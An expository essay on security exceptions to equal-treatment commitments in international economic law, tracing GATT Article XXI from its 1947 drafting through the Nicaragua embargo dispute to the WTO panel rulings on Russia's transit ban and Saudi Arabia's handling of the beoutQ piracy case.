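# National-security exceptions and non-discrimination commitments in international agreements

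## Equal-treatment promises and the security exceptions attached to them

In many international agreements, governments promise equal treatment, meaning that they will not treat one country, or its goods, firms or citizens, worse than another country's or their own. Diebold (2010), in *Non-Discrimination and the Pillars of International Economic Law*, finds such promises in almost every branch of international economic law, from trade in goods and services to foreign investment and intellectual property. Many of these agreements also contain a security exception, a clause that lets a party protect its security by departing from its commitments. If a government can set equal treatment aside just by naming a security reason, it has promised little, but it may refuse to promise anything if it can never do so.

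Diplomats and lawyers have argued about how to balance equal treatment against security exceptions since the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. The argument has become more pressing. Pinchis-Paulsen, in *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security*, an archival study of the origins of the GATT's security exception, called the number of WTO disputes over national security unprecedented. Staiger (2026), writing as the WTO's chief economist in *After MC14*, lists the wider use of security-based trade measures among the changes the organisation has struggled to respond to. Governments face the same question over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which firms sell across borders and armed forces also want.

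### Equal treatment of states and equal treatment of persons

The word "non-discrimination" has two meanings in international law. A customs service that charges a 10 per cent duty on smartphones from one country and nothing on the same smartphones from another discriminates between states, because the duty depends on where the phone comes from. A public hospital that turns a patient away because of her religion discriminates between persons, even if she is a citizen and no other country is involved.

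Most-favoured-nation treatment, one of two forms of non-discrimination between states, is the duty to give every party the best treatment given to any country. Under Article I of the GATT, reprinted in *GATT 1947 (Edited)*, a party that grants an advantage to one country's product must extend it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product of every other party. So a government that cuts its tariff on one partner's phones from 10 per cent to 4 must also charge 4 per cent on phones from every other party.

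National treatment is the duty to treat foreign goods, services or investors no worse than domestic ones. *Rules on non-discrimination*, a chapter in a 2016 textbook on WTO law, gives the example that a country may not treat imported chocolate less favourably than its own once the chocolate is on the market, nor a foreign coffeehouse less favourably than a local one. The WTO's 1998 booklet *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* explains that a government may still collect import duty at the border, but once the goods are on the market it may not tax them more heavily or apply harsher rules of sale than it does for domestic goods.

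Countries with little bargaining power have the most to gain from most-favoured-nation treatment because, as the WTO (1996) has pointed out, they receive the best terms that anyone negotiates. Risvas's *Non-Discrimination in International Law* traces a historical link between such clauses and the sovereign equality of states. The promise has never been absolute, and some exceptions have nothing to do with security. Members of customs unions and free-trade areas may favour one another, and a 1979 decision allows preferences for developing countries.

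Non-discrimination between persons belongs to human-rights law. Article 26 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* guarantees everyone the equal protection of the law, whatever their race, sex, religion, national origin or other status. *General Comment No. 18 Non-discrimination* (1989), issued by the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, defines discrimination as any distinction on such a ground that has the purpose or effect of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. The guarantee covers foreigners as well as citizens, although the Committee observed in a comment collected in *Equality and Discrimination* that a number of countries deny foreigners rights that the Covenant gives them.

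Human rights law and trade law also differ in how a government can justify unequal treatment. Under *General Comment No. 18*, unequal treatment is not discrimination if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate under the Covenant, so a government can defend a distinction without invoking an exception. In trade law, it usually needs one. For example, a higher duty on one country's phones breaches most-favoured-nation treatment however sensible the reason.

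### How an exception works

Suppose a government bans network routers made in country B, on the ground that B's intelligence services could tamper with them, but still admits routers from country C. B complains to the WTO, where a small panel of adjudicators appointed for that dispute hears the case. B first has to show that the ban breaks the government's promise of equal treatment, which is easy because C's routers are admitted and B's are not. If the government then invokes an exception, it has to prove that the exception applies. The WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*, an index of rulings on the GATT clause that covers matters such as health and conservation, records a panel putting this burden on Canada in 1984, in a dispute over its review of foreign investment. The ban can stay if the exception applies; otherwise, the government has to change it or face the consequences of a breach.

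All this assumes that someone has the authority to review a government's use of the exception. If the treaty has no court, or the clause bars the court from reviewing the matter, a government satisfies the exception by invoking it.

Some lawyers object to treating an exception as an excuse for a breach. Henckels (2020) argues in *Permission to Act* that exceptions are permissions that limit the promise itself, so a government that stays within them has done nothing that needs excusing. The disagreement is partly about symbolism, but it also affects when a tribunal considers the exception. On Henckels's view, the tribunal should decide at the outset whether the exception applies, before it treats the government as a wrongdoer with a defence.

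A scope exclusion avoids the whole procedure by keeping an activity outside an agreement altogether. The investment treaty between Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, one of Henckels's examples, provides that concessions to extract energy resources "shall not be covered by this Agreement". If a trade treaty similarly excluded network equipment, B would have no promise to rely on. The importing government would never have to invoke an exception, so nobody could count how often it had used its freedom to discriminate.

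A derogation is a declared, temporary suspension of some human-rights duties in a public emergency, and it is subject to stricter requirements than either device. Under Article 4 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a government must officially proclaim the emergency, suspend no more than the situation strictly requires, and tell the other parties what it has suspended and why. The derogation must also end when the emergency does, whereas a router ban under a security exception might last for decades.

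### What the drafters can vary

Much depends on whether a clause covers measures that are "necessary" for security or measures that a government "considers necessary". A 1995 investment treaty between Germany and India uses the first wording. It allows restrictions "to the extent necessary" to protect essential security interests, the phrase most treaties use for what a security exception protects. An adjudicator interpreting "necessary" can borrow from trade law. In 1990 a GATT panel reviewing Thailand's ban on imported cigarettes accepted that smoking was a serious health risk, but ruled against Thailand because it thought the country could reasonably have used a measure that did less damage to its commitments. In the router case, an adjudicator would similarly ask whether inspections or a ban confined to military networks might be enough.

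The words "it considers" in GATT Article XXI, the security exception, make it a self-judging clause, under which the state invoking it decides, wholly or partly, whether it has met the conditions. How far these words reach is disputed. The United States has long held that they put the entire question beyond review, a position that *GATT Article XXI, the Continuous Quest for Clarifying its Material Scope* (Direk, 2019) sets out and rejects. The first WTO panel to rule on the point, also in 2019, left the government to decide whether its measure was necessary, but the panel itself would decide whether the circumstances listed in the article existed and whether the government had acted in good faith. Good-faith review is a limited check on sincerity and plausible connection. The blog post *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* explains that it set a minimum requirement of plausibility,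 under which the measure must bear some credible relation to the security interest the government has named.

Treaty drafters also choose whether to limit the exception to listed circumstances. Article XXI confines self-judged action to nuclear materials, to arms traffic and military supplies, and to "war or other emergency in international relations". A ban on civilian routers when there is no war or emergency would be hard to justify under any of these. The 2012 US model investment treaty includes the words "it considers necessary" but has no list, so a government need only cite an essential security interest.

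Unlike Article XXI, Article XX, on general exceptions, opens by forbidding governments to apply an excepted measure as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as a disguised restriction on trade. The idea goes back to talks in London in 1946, where the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg complained that governments often misused animal and plant health rules to shelter their own producers. Delegates agreed to begin the clause with a sentence against abuse. At a later session in Geneva they dropped a stricter condition on health measures, partly because the opening sentence already protected exporters.

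These words would help country B. It could point out that C's intelligence services have the same powers over C's manufacturers, and ask why the importing country still admits C's routers. Under Article XXI, B could use that comparison only as evidence that the importing government is insincere. But the protection these words give depends on how strictly adjudicators apply them. In 1979 the United States banned Canadian tuna after Canada seized American fishing boats. A panel thought the ban was not necessarily arbitrary, since the United States had taken similar action against Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru for similar reasons. It also found no disguised restriction, because the United States had publicly announced the ban as a trade measure. Canada objected, with some justification, that announcing a restriction should not be enough to clear it.

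Drafters can also attach duties to the use of an exception, as other GATT rules do. A government that restricts imports to protect its currency reserves must publish a timetable for lifting the restrictions, or justify not having one, and must begin consultations in a WTO committee within four months. Under Article XX(j), a government that departs from other GATT rules to deal with a shortage must stop once the conditions that led to the measure have ended. Article XXI contains no duty to notify, to give reasons or to end the measure. Its first paragraph even lets a government withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Notification duties would not solve every problem, however. At the WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026, Staiger heard repeated complaints that members chronically neglect the ones they already have.

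Finally, a treaty can allow or exclude outside review. The trade agreement between the United States and Peru effectively excludes it, because once a party invokes the security exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". India's model investment treaty calls the question "non-justiciable", meaning that no tribunal may rule on it.

### The case for a wide exception

A serious argument for a wide exception is that no state will let outsiders decide what its survival requires. If the exception were narrow, many states would not sign, and those that had signed would openly break the promise in a security crisis. An open breach might damage the treaty more than a generous clause would. Hahn opens *Vital Interests and the Law of GATT* by describing the GATT as an agreement of "great flexibility", especially in its exceptions. That flexibility may be why so many governments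 could accept it.

The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asks WTO members to adopt a binding interpretation of the security exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property. According to the passage reproduced in a blog post, *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether the listed circumstances existed, and a panel would only note that the member had invoked the clause. The United States argues that litigation is futile because no member would or should withdraw a measure that it considers necessary to its security. Other members have not yet agreed to the proposal. The WTO (2026) reported in October that reform talks were continuing on four tracks, while Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) rated the prospects of agreement as poor.

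The argument shows that states need an exception, but not how broad it must be. Governments accepted timetables and committee hearings for import restrictions in a balance-of-payments crisis, even though such a crisis is serious for the country involved. A ruling can also be useful when the measure stays in place, since it can still settle what the injured country may claim in return. The Biden administration accepted part of this reasoning in December 2024. It proposed that a member hurt by a security measure should bring a non-violation complaint, a claim that a measure has taken away expected trade benefits whether or not it breaks a rule. The member could then obtain a "rebalancing" without any judgment on the security reasons. It is unclear whether the Trump administration agrees.

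There is also some reason to doubt that the current American proposal is meant to preserve the promise of equal treatment. In a December 2025 paper, the United States (2025) called most-favoured-nation treatment itself "unsuitable for this era". Still, the claim about participation is hard to refute, because nobody can observe the treaties that states would have refused to sign.

### When an exception hollows out a promise

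Critics often say that a security exception has hollowed out the promise it qualifies. The charge can be made precise enough to test with four questions:

1. How much conduct does the exception cover?
2. Who can check its use?
3. What does invoking it cost?
4. Do states still behave differently because of the promise?

What a security exception covers depends on its text and on how governments read it. A closed list of qualifying circumstances constrains nobody if governments treat every trade dispute as an emergency. A committee in which other governments demand explanations can also check the use of an exception, though less strongly than a court.

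A government that departs from equal treatment may have to compensate its trading partners, or may face retaliation or embarrassment. Under the GATT, for example, when countries form a customs union and one of them raises a duty above its agreed ceiling, the union must offer compensation, and trading partners that find the offer inadequate may withdraw concessions of equivalent value. If invoking a security exception had the same consequences, fewer governments would be tempted to use it as a pretext for protecting an industry.

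Whether the promise changes governments' behaviour matters most and is hardest to establish, because it requires guessing what they would have done without it. Signs include a government narrowing a measure after other parties object, or declining to invoke security when doing so would have been convenient. Rare use of the exception proves little by itself, since a government may have had no occasion to use it. The four answers also need not agree. A clause that covers almost anything and is subject to no review may do little harm for decades if governments are reluctant to invoke it, while a tightly drafted clause that a court can enforce may fail the first time a powerful state ignores the judgment.

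## The security exception in the 1947 trade agreement and its first fifty years

Article XXI of the GATT begins "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed", so it overrides every promise in the treaty, including most-favoured-nation treatment. Three lettered paragraphs follow. Paragraph (a) is the right to withhold information on security grounds. Under paragraph (b), a party may take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, as long as the action falls under one of three headings:

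- (i) it relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or to their raw materials;
- (ii) it relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that "directly or indirectly" supplies a military establishment;
- (iii) the government takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (c) covers action a party takes to meet its United Nations obligations on peace and security, such as sanctions ordered by the Security Council.

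Heading (ii) covers much more than weapons. At a drafting session in 1947, someone asked whether a country could restrict exports of iron ore that would go to ordinary smelting works but eventually be used to make another country's weapons. The answer was that it could, if the exporting country "is satisfied" that the ultimate purpose was military supply. The GATT's own guide to the article records the exchange, and D'Amato (1995) reprinted the guide for the US Senate in *National Security Provisions of the GATT Treaty as Applied to Economic Embargoes*. Heading (iii) does not limit the goods, so a government that can point to an emergency may embargo any product, whether or not it has a military use.

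The words "it considers" appear at the start of paragraph (b), before the list, which has led to a dispute over whether they govern only the word "necessary" or everything that follows. No tribunal chose between these readings until a WTO panel did so in 2019.

### The drafting, 1946 to 1947

The United States proposed the clause for the charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO), a planned body whose rules governments were negotiating alongside the GATT. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) summarises Pinchis-Paulsen's research in the US archives, which found that American officials disagreed about how broad the clause should be. State Department officials wanted a narrow exception, to stop other governments using it to escape their commitments, while defence officials wanted a broad one that left each government with absolute authority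 to depart from the rules.

The two sides compromised on the wording. An early version referred to "war or imminent threat of war". Officials replaced "imminent threat of war" with "international emergency" because they did not want a trade treaty to publicise preparations for war. They later changed this to "emergency in international relations" to make clear that an economic emergency would not qualify.

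In the New York draft of early 1947, reproduced in the blog series *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018), security was still one of the general exceptions. The opening sentence of those exceptions, which barred arbitrary discrimination and survives in Article XX, therefore applied to security measures too. The draft also lacked the word "considers", as a later post in the series points out. At Geneva that summer, delegates moved security to its own article at the end of the charter. The new article omitted the sentence against discrimination and included the words "it considers".

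US documents conflict on the purpose of the new wording. Pinchis-Paulsen (2019), in *Trade Multilateralism and National Security*, concludes from the minutes of the US delegation's meetings in Geneva that the delegation vigorously opposed language entrenching unilateral interpretation, which it thought would surely destroy the ITO. Yet a US paper of 15 September 1947, quoted in *More GATT Article XXI Negotiating History* (2018), lists the exceptions among changes that answered comments from the Senate Finance Committee. According to the paper, the wording made clear that members could apply the exceptions "as they themselves determine". Perhaps the negotiators accepted wording that senators and diplomats could interpret differently. One government's private papers are weak evidence of what the other governments agreed to.

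The discussion among delegations is better evidence. Asked on 24 July 1947 what "essential security interests" meant, the American delegate John Leddy explained that an exception for any measure relating to a member's security would permit "anything under the sun". The drafters had to allow real security measures without letting countries use security as a cover for commercial protection. The chairman replied that the only guarantee against such abuse was the spirit in which members interpreted the provisions.

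Delegates also discussed what an injured country could do. They were told that nobody could challenge an action under the exception as a violation, but that a member harmed by it could still seek redress through the ordinary disputes procedure. Australia dropped its objection to the mention of fissionable materials because of this assurance. The delegates rejected a note stating this explicitly because they thought it unnecessary.

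In 1948 the negotiators finished the ITO charter in Havana, adding an article on how to divide political disputes between the ITO and the United Nations. The United States never ratified the charter, so the GATT kept its security exception without the organisation that was meant to oversee it.

### From export licences to a quota on shoes

The first dispute came in June 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained to the GATT's members (the "contracting parties") about American export licensing. Since 1948 the United States had required licences for exports to some countries but not others. According to a case summary in the WTO's *Article XXI*, a Commerce Department official told Congress that the government was licensing shipments to Western Europe fairly freely while it "carefully restricted" those to Eastern Europe. The United States did not deny that it treated countries differently. It relied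 on heading (ii), which covers military supplies, and cited paragraph (a) in refusing to name the goods it considered most strategic.

According to GATT's *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949), the Czechoslovak delegate, Augenthaler, complained that the United States had expanded the concept of war material so far that nobody knew what it covered. The American delegate replied that the controls affected only 200 of 3,000 groups of goods. Augenthaler also warned that governments could use the clause to restrict imports by arguing that dependence on foreign supplies undermined their security.

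The contracting parties rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with India, Lebanon and Syria abstaining. They gave no joint reasons, and individual delegates gave different ones. Britain's delegate thought that each country must be the final judge of its own security. Pakistan's delegate voted against the complaint because Czechoslovakia had not proved it, which implies that the parties could have upheld a complaint with better evidence. Czechoslovakia may have had a stronger case than the vote suggests. In a 1983 memo that D'Amato also reprinted, Sherman Unger, the Commerce Department's general counsel, wrote that Western embargoes in those years had extended to common industrial raw materials, and that Czechoslovakia was among the targets.

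Over the next two decades, governments invoked Article XXI for openly political boycotts and met little resistance. In 1961, when Portugal was joining the GATT, Ghana cited the conflict in Angola, then a Portuguese colony, to justify its boycott of Portuguese goods. Ghana, which has no border with Angola, argued that each party was the "sole judge" of its security needs and that a potential danger was enough to invoke the article. No ruling followed. The United States cited the article for its 1962 embargo on Cuba, which nobody formally raised before the contracting parties. In 1970 the United Arab Republic (Egypt) defended the Arab League's boycott of Israel and of firms dealing with Israel as the result of a long state of war. It declined to discuss the matter in the GATT, and several members of the working party on its accession agreed that the boycott was political.

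In November 1975 Sweden used a security argument to justify a quota on certain footwear from all countries. It said that falling domestic production had become a "critical threat" to its emergency planning. Sweden wanted enough factories to meet its people's basic needs if a war cut off supplies. Swedish negotiators had made the same argument about clothing in talks with Hong Kong around 1970, when they said that Sweden had once considered using Article XXI but had not pursued the idea.

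The quota was hard to justify under the article's wording. Heading (iii) covers action in time of war or emergency, and Sweden was at peace. Heading (ii) might cover army boots but hardly ordinary plastic shoes. The Swedish government may have seen the difficulty, since it claimed only that the quota conformed to the "spirit" of the article. Many members of the GATT Council, its standing body, doubted the justification, and many reserved their rights. Sweden offered to consult, and ended the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in July 1977. It is unclear whether the criticism hastened this. Lashyn, in *Opening Pandora's Box with Caution*, calls the quota one of the best illustrations of how far abuse of the article can go, and notes that nobody challenged it before a panel.

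The other governments had each named an adversary whose conduct they wanted to change or whose strength they wanted to limit, but Sweden saw the danger in the imports themselves, whoever made them. Any industry whose products people would need in a war can make this argument, whether it produces food, steel or medicine, and the argument gets stronger as foreign competitors win more of the market. Augenthaler had predicted this kind of protection, which Leddy had said the drafters meant to exclude. The quota favored Swedish producers over all foreign ones without singling out any of them, so a rule against discrimination between exporting countries would have done little to stop it.

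### The Falklands embargo and the 1982 decision

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the European Economic Community (EEC), its member states, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina indefinitely, even though only Britain was fighting. The EEC said it was exercising "inherent rights" reflected in Article XXI, whose exercise required "neither notification, justification nor approval". Canada said that the GATT had no competence over a political issue. Australia relied on paragraph (c), although the Security Council's resolution had not ordered trade sanctions, only a ceasefire and withdrawal. The United States, which had not joined the import embargo, told the GATT Council that the contracting parties had no power to question a member's judgment of its own security.

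Argentina replied that a government invoking Article XXI had to state its security reasons, and that all trade restrictions had to be notified, discussed and justified. The embargo ended in June, but Argentina kept pressing for an interpretation of the article. In November 1982 it obtained two texts instead. One was a ministerial declaration in which the parties undertook not to restrict trade for non-economic reasons in ways "not consistent with the General Agreement", but it did not specify which restrictions were consistent.

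The other text, the Decision Concerning Article XXI, has three operative points. Governments should inform the other parties "to the fullest extent possible" of trade measures they take under the article, though they may withhold information under Article XXI(a). All parties affected by such measures "retain their full rights" under the GATT. The Council may be asked to return to the subject later.

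The decision recommends notification but does not require it, contrary to Lashyn's reading. The parties wrote "should", let governments withhold whatever they consider sensitive, and set no deadline or penalty for failing to notify. Argentina's one valuable gain was the parties' written acceptance that a country affected by a security measure kept its rights, which Nicaragua relied on three years later.

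### Nicaragua and the panel that could not judge

The first of Nicaragua's two complaints against the United States in the 1980s concerned sugar. The United States had cut Nicaragua's share of its import quota and given the difference to El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The United States did not invoke any exception or try to defend the cut in GATT terms, and in 1984 a panel found that it had broken the rules on sharing out quotas.

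On 1 May 1985 President Reagan declared Nicaragua's policies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security and banned all trade with the country from 7 May, except exports to the rebels fighting its government. This time the United States invoked heading (iii). Nicaragua answered that a small developing country could not threaten the United States, that the two countries were not at war and still had full diplomatic relations, and that a government could not rely on an emergency it had created. Raghavan (1985), in *Nicaragua*, reported considerable criticism of the embargo at the Council's meeting that month.

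The United States refused consultations and at first opposed a panel. Because the Council worked by consensus, the United States could then insist that the panel not examine whether the security claim was valid or what had motivated it, and Nicaragua accepted this condition. GATT's *United States* (1986), the panel's report, therefore concluded that the panel could not determine whether the United States was complying with its obligations.

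Nicaragua's remaining claim was a non-violation complaint, the route to redress that delegates had promised in 1947. The United States accepted that invoking Article XXI did not bar such a complaint, but argued that a ruling would serve no purpose in this case. The panel largely agreed. The United States had no obligation to lift the embargo unless it was found unlawful, and letting Nicaragua withdraw trade concessions from the United States would have been useless because the embargo had already stopped trade in both directions. The panel therefore declined to rule on whether a security measure could ever support such a complaint. It also refused, on procedural grounds, to recommend a waiver letting other countries favour Nicaraguan goods to make up for the loss.

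The American share of Nicaragua's trade fell from 30.4 per cent in 1980 to 14.9 per cent in 1984. Under the embargo, it fell to 5.4 per cent in 1985. Nicaragua estimated its direct losses that year at $93.3 million. The GATT panel said the embargo had severe effects and was contrary to the treaty's basic aims, whether or not Article XXI justified it. The panel also asked how the parties could prevent excessive use of the article if only the government invoking it could interpret it.

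The parties never answered, and the Council never adopted the report. Raghavan (1987), in *Council on Thursday Again Puts Off Action on Nicaraguan Issue*, wrote that the United States had blocked every step except taking note of the report, although the International Court of Justice had by then rejected the US security argument under a different treaty. The United States ended the embargo in 1990, after Nicaraguans voted out their government, and announced that the emergency was over.

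### Yugoslavia and Helms-Burton

In 1992, a panel with standard terms of reference nearly heard a security case. The European Community had cited Article XXI when it withdrew trade preferences from Yugoslavia as the country broke apart, and had then restored benefits only to the republics it thought were contributing to peace. Yugoslavia objected that this favoured some of one country's goods over others. The Council agreed to a panel, but the case lapsed in a dispute over which state, if any, had inherited Yugoslavia's membership.

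When the WTO opened in 1995, governments lost the power to veto a dispute panel on their own conduct. That November, Senator D'Amato put the GATT's guide into the Congressional Record to show that the United States could lawfully punish foreign companies for dealing with Iran's oil industry. In March 1996, Congress passed a similar law on Cuba, the Helms-Burton Act. It let Americans whose property Cuba had confiscated sue foreign companies that used it, and barred those companies' executives from the United States.

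The European Community complained, and the WTO set up a panel in November 1996. The United States replied that the law was a matter of foreign policy and security, which the WTO had no authority to judge, and refused to take part. Both sides seem to have wanted to avoid a ruling. The United States might have defied the new court if it had lost, and a ruling in its favor would have left the exception without limits. In April 1997 the two sides reached an understanding. Europe suspended its case, and the United States agreed to keep the lawsuits on hold and to ask Congress for power to waive the travel ban. The panel's authority lapsed a year later without a ruling.

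### Restraint, or a question left open

On one reading, governments kept the exception narrow during these fifty years by using it sparingly. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen write that governments relied on it only sporadically because they understood that it was dangerous to the trading system. In a 1958 memo that Pinchis-Paulsen found, a State Department lawyer wrote that nobody had yet invoked the emergency heading, although the GATT's first decade had included the Berlin airlift, the Korean War and the closing of the Suez Canal.

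Governments were less restrained, however, than the small number of recorded cases suggests. Article XXI did not require them to report their measures, and those that embargoed Argentina in 1982 said that many parties had used the article without notice or challenge. Most of the communist countries subject to Western export controls were outside the GATT, so the West could discriminate against them without an exception.

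Restraint better explains why cases like Sweden's were rare. Governments faced constant pressure to protect industries, yet they rarely justified that protection on security grounds. Unger's 1983 memo suggests one reason. He thought the article would cover the import sanctions his government was planning, but urged it to avoid measures that would "debase the national security standard" and invite others to copy them. Fear of being copied can deter a large exporter from using the exception to protect its shoemakers. That fear gives much less protection to a country like Nicaragua, which could hardly have hurt the United States by copying the embargo.

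The evidence better supports the other reading, that the parties never settled who decides. Scholars who reject the American position have a fair case. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) argues that practice since 1949 does not show the clause to be entirely self-judging, and the standard panel agreed for Yugoslavia supports that argument. But Ghana and the EEC took much the same view as the United States when they imposed restrictions themselves, and in 1985 a British minister told the House of Lords that the article permits any party to take action it considers necessary (Hansard, 1985). The parties put off an interpretation in 1982 and took the question away from the panel in 1985, and Europe and the United States settled in 1997. The parties could leave the question open as long as few governments cited security to protect their industries, and that restraint still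 depended on the spirit the chairman had invoked in Geneva.

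## The first rulings: Russia's transit ban and Saudi Arabia's refusal to act on piracy

In March 2017 the WTO set up a panel to hear Ukraine's complaint about Russian restrictions on road and rail freight, and the panel ruled on Article XXI in 2019. Its report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), traces the dispute to Ukraine's change of government in February 2014. Ukraine then declined to join the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union and signed an association agreement with the European Union. The United States, the EU and others imposed sanctions on Russia after the events of that year, and in August Russia banned many foods from those countries. In November it also stopped certain banned foods from crossing its territory from Ukraine by way of Belarus.

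Russia imposed its main restrictions in 2016. On 1 January, the day Ukraine and the EU began to apply the trade part of their agreement, Russia closed its border with Ukraine to freight bound for Kazakhstan. Lorries and trains had to go through Belarus instead, carrying identification seals and registration cards. In July, Russia extended the rule to freight bound for Kyrgyzstan and banned transit to both countries for foods under its sanctions and any goods on which the Eurasian Economic Union charged import duty. The Kazakh or Kyrgyz government could ask for an exemption, but Ukraine said Russia had never granted one.

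Article V of the GATT guarantees freedom of transit. It also forbids governments to treat goods in transit differently based on their origin or destination, so the case involved a promise of equal treatment.

Russia did not answer these claims. It said that it had acted in response to an emergency that arose in 2014 and that it alone could judge what its security required. It argued that the panel should therefore record only that Russia had invoked Article XXI. The United States supported Russia on this point despite its own sanctions against the country. In a letter of November 2017, it told the panel's chair that the panel had no authority to review the matter. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction, since the WTO's members had referred the complaint to it. But it called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal criteria existed for judging what a state considers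 essential to its security.

Most of the other governments that made submissions thought a panel could review the claim, but they disagreed about how far the review could go. The EU argued that "it considers" applied only to the word "necessary". Canada and Singapore thought the government invoking the clause should also judge whether there was an emergency, as long as it did so in good faith.

### What the panel decided for itself

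The WTO panel accepted that grammar alone could not settle how much of the provision the words "it considers" apply to. It rejected the widest reading, under which they also apply to the three headings. The panel reasoned that the headings exist to limit a government's discretion, and could not do so if the government alone decided whether it had met them.

The panel also thought that the headings describe facts an outsider can establish. For example, an outsider can check from the dates whether a government acted during a war. In its view, the drafting history supported this reading, while later practice showed no common understanding of the article.

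The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". Political and economic disputes, however serious, qualify only if they give rise to defence or military interests or to an interest in maintaining law and public order. The American drafters had in mind the years from 1939 to 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but still needed to protect itself.

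Russia was reluctant to say what its emergency was. At the second hearing it asked the panel, as a "hypothetical question", whether it would be an emergency if a neighbouring country suffered unrest near the border and lost control of it, if refugees crossed it, and if other countries imposed sanctions without United Nations approval. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative pointed to a report on Ukraine's trade policy in which Ukraine had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel thought this identified the situation clearly enough. It then found that an emergency had existed since 2014, relying on UN General Assembly resolutions and the sanctions against Russia.

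The panel also held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. Nicaragua had argued in 1985 that a government could not rely on an emergency it had created, and this ruling makes that argument hard to sustain. Russia could therefore rely on a conflict in which the General Assembly had condemned its occupation of Crimea.

### The government's own judgment and the plausibility requirement

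A government has much more freedom in choosing the interests it wants to protect. The WTO panel described essential security interests as those connected with a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping law and order at home. Each government may generally define these interests for itself, but must do so in good faith. It may not, for instance, relabel a commercial interest as a security interest to escape its obligations.

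The government must also state its interests well enough to show that they are genuine. In a war those interests are obvious, but a government relying on an emergency further removed from armed conflict must be more specific. Russia had never expressly named its interests, and the panel called its account "minimally satisfactory" only because the conflict was so close to war and so plainly affected the border.

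The panel held that good faith also requires at least a plausible connection between the interests and the measure. A measure fails if it is so remote from the emergency, or so unrelated to it, that the government could not plausibly have adopted it to protect those interests. If the measure passes, the government alone decides whether it is necessary. A panel does not consider whether a milder measure would have worked, unlike the GATT panel that ruled against Thailand's ban on imported cigarettes.

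Ukraine's best argument, based on timing, was that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the EU. The panel agreed that they were a direct response to that agreement but called this "only a partial explanation". It considered Ukraine's choice of the EU over the Russian-led union closely connected to the events that had produced the emergency. All the restrictions limited Ukrainian traffic across Russia while an armed conflict affected the border between the two countries. The panel could not call the link between the restrictions and the emergency implausible, even though some trade still crossed parts of that border.

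Russia therefore won. The panel dealt with the exception first and never ruled that Russia had broken its promise. Henckels recommends this order for treating exceptions as permissions. In case of an appeal, the panel added that Ukraine would have had a good case in normal times, both on freedom of transit and on the rule against distinctions. According to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, it is unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach. The WTO's members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, three weeks after its publication. Russia kept its restrictions, but both Russia and the United States had lost the argument that no panel could review them.

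### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

The second case began on 5 June 2017, when Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, closed its borders to Qataris and gave those already in the country 14 days to leave. It accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and extremism, which Qatar denied. According to the WTO panel's report, *Saudi Arabia* (2020), the Saudi government then blocked the website of beIN, a Qatari company with exclusive rights to broadcast the main European football leagues and many other competitions in Saudi Arabia. In July the monetary authority prohibited payments to the company.

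In August 2017 a pirate service called beoutQ (a play on beIN's name that reads as "be out Qatar") began streaming beIN's channels with its own logo in place of beIN's. Shops in Saudi Arabia were soon selling beoutQ's set-top boxes for about $100. The service also sold advertising, including one package for English Premier League matches priced at about $667,000.

Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, whose security exception has the same wording as the GATT's on the points in dispute. The United States Trade Representative (USTR) lists national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment among the obligations Qatar cited. The panel concentrated on two complaints. The first was that Saudi lawyers would not represent beIN in court because they feared punishment under what Qatar called "anti-sympathy measures", which made it risky to show support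 for Qatar. The second was that the authorities had not prosecuted beoutQ, although European football's governing body, UEFA, and BBC Studios had sent them evidence against it. The panel found that Saudi Arabia had broken TRIPS on both counts, then considered the security exception.

It arranged the reasoning from the Russian case as four questions:

1. Is there a war or other emergency in international relations?
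2. Did the government act during it?
3. Has the government stated its essential security interests clearly enough for a panel to look for a link between them and its action?
4. Is the action so remote from the emergency that the government could not plausibly have considered it necessary to protect those interests?

Saudi Arabia and Qatar both accepted this approach in general, while the United States and Bahrain again argued that the whole provision was self-judging.

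The WTO panel readily found an emergency, reasoning that states rarely break off all relations and usually do so as a last resort. It also treated repeated accusations of terrorism as evidence of heightened tension, without deciding whether they were true. Qatar and Japan objected that it would be circular to let Saudi Arabia break off relations and then cite the break as the emergency that justified it. The panel avoided this problem because Qatar was challenging the treatment of beIN and beoutQ, not the break itself. It therefore remains unclear whether a government can justify an embargo by citing the embargo as its main evidence of an emergency.

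Saudi Arabia said that it was protecting itself "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism", and the panel did not require a more precise explanation. The panel then accepted the anti-sympathy measures. Saudi Arabia had chosen to end all contact with Qataris and barred them from the country, so it was not implausible that it would also keep them away from its lawyers and courts.

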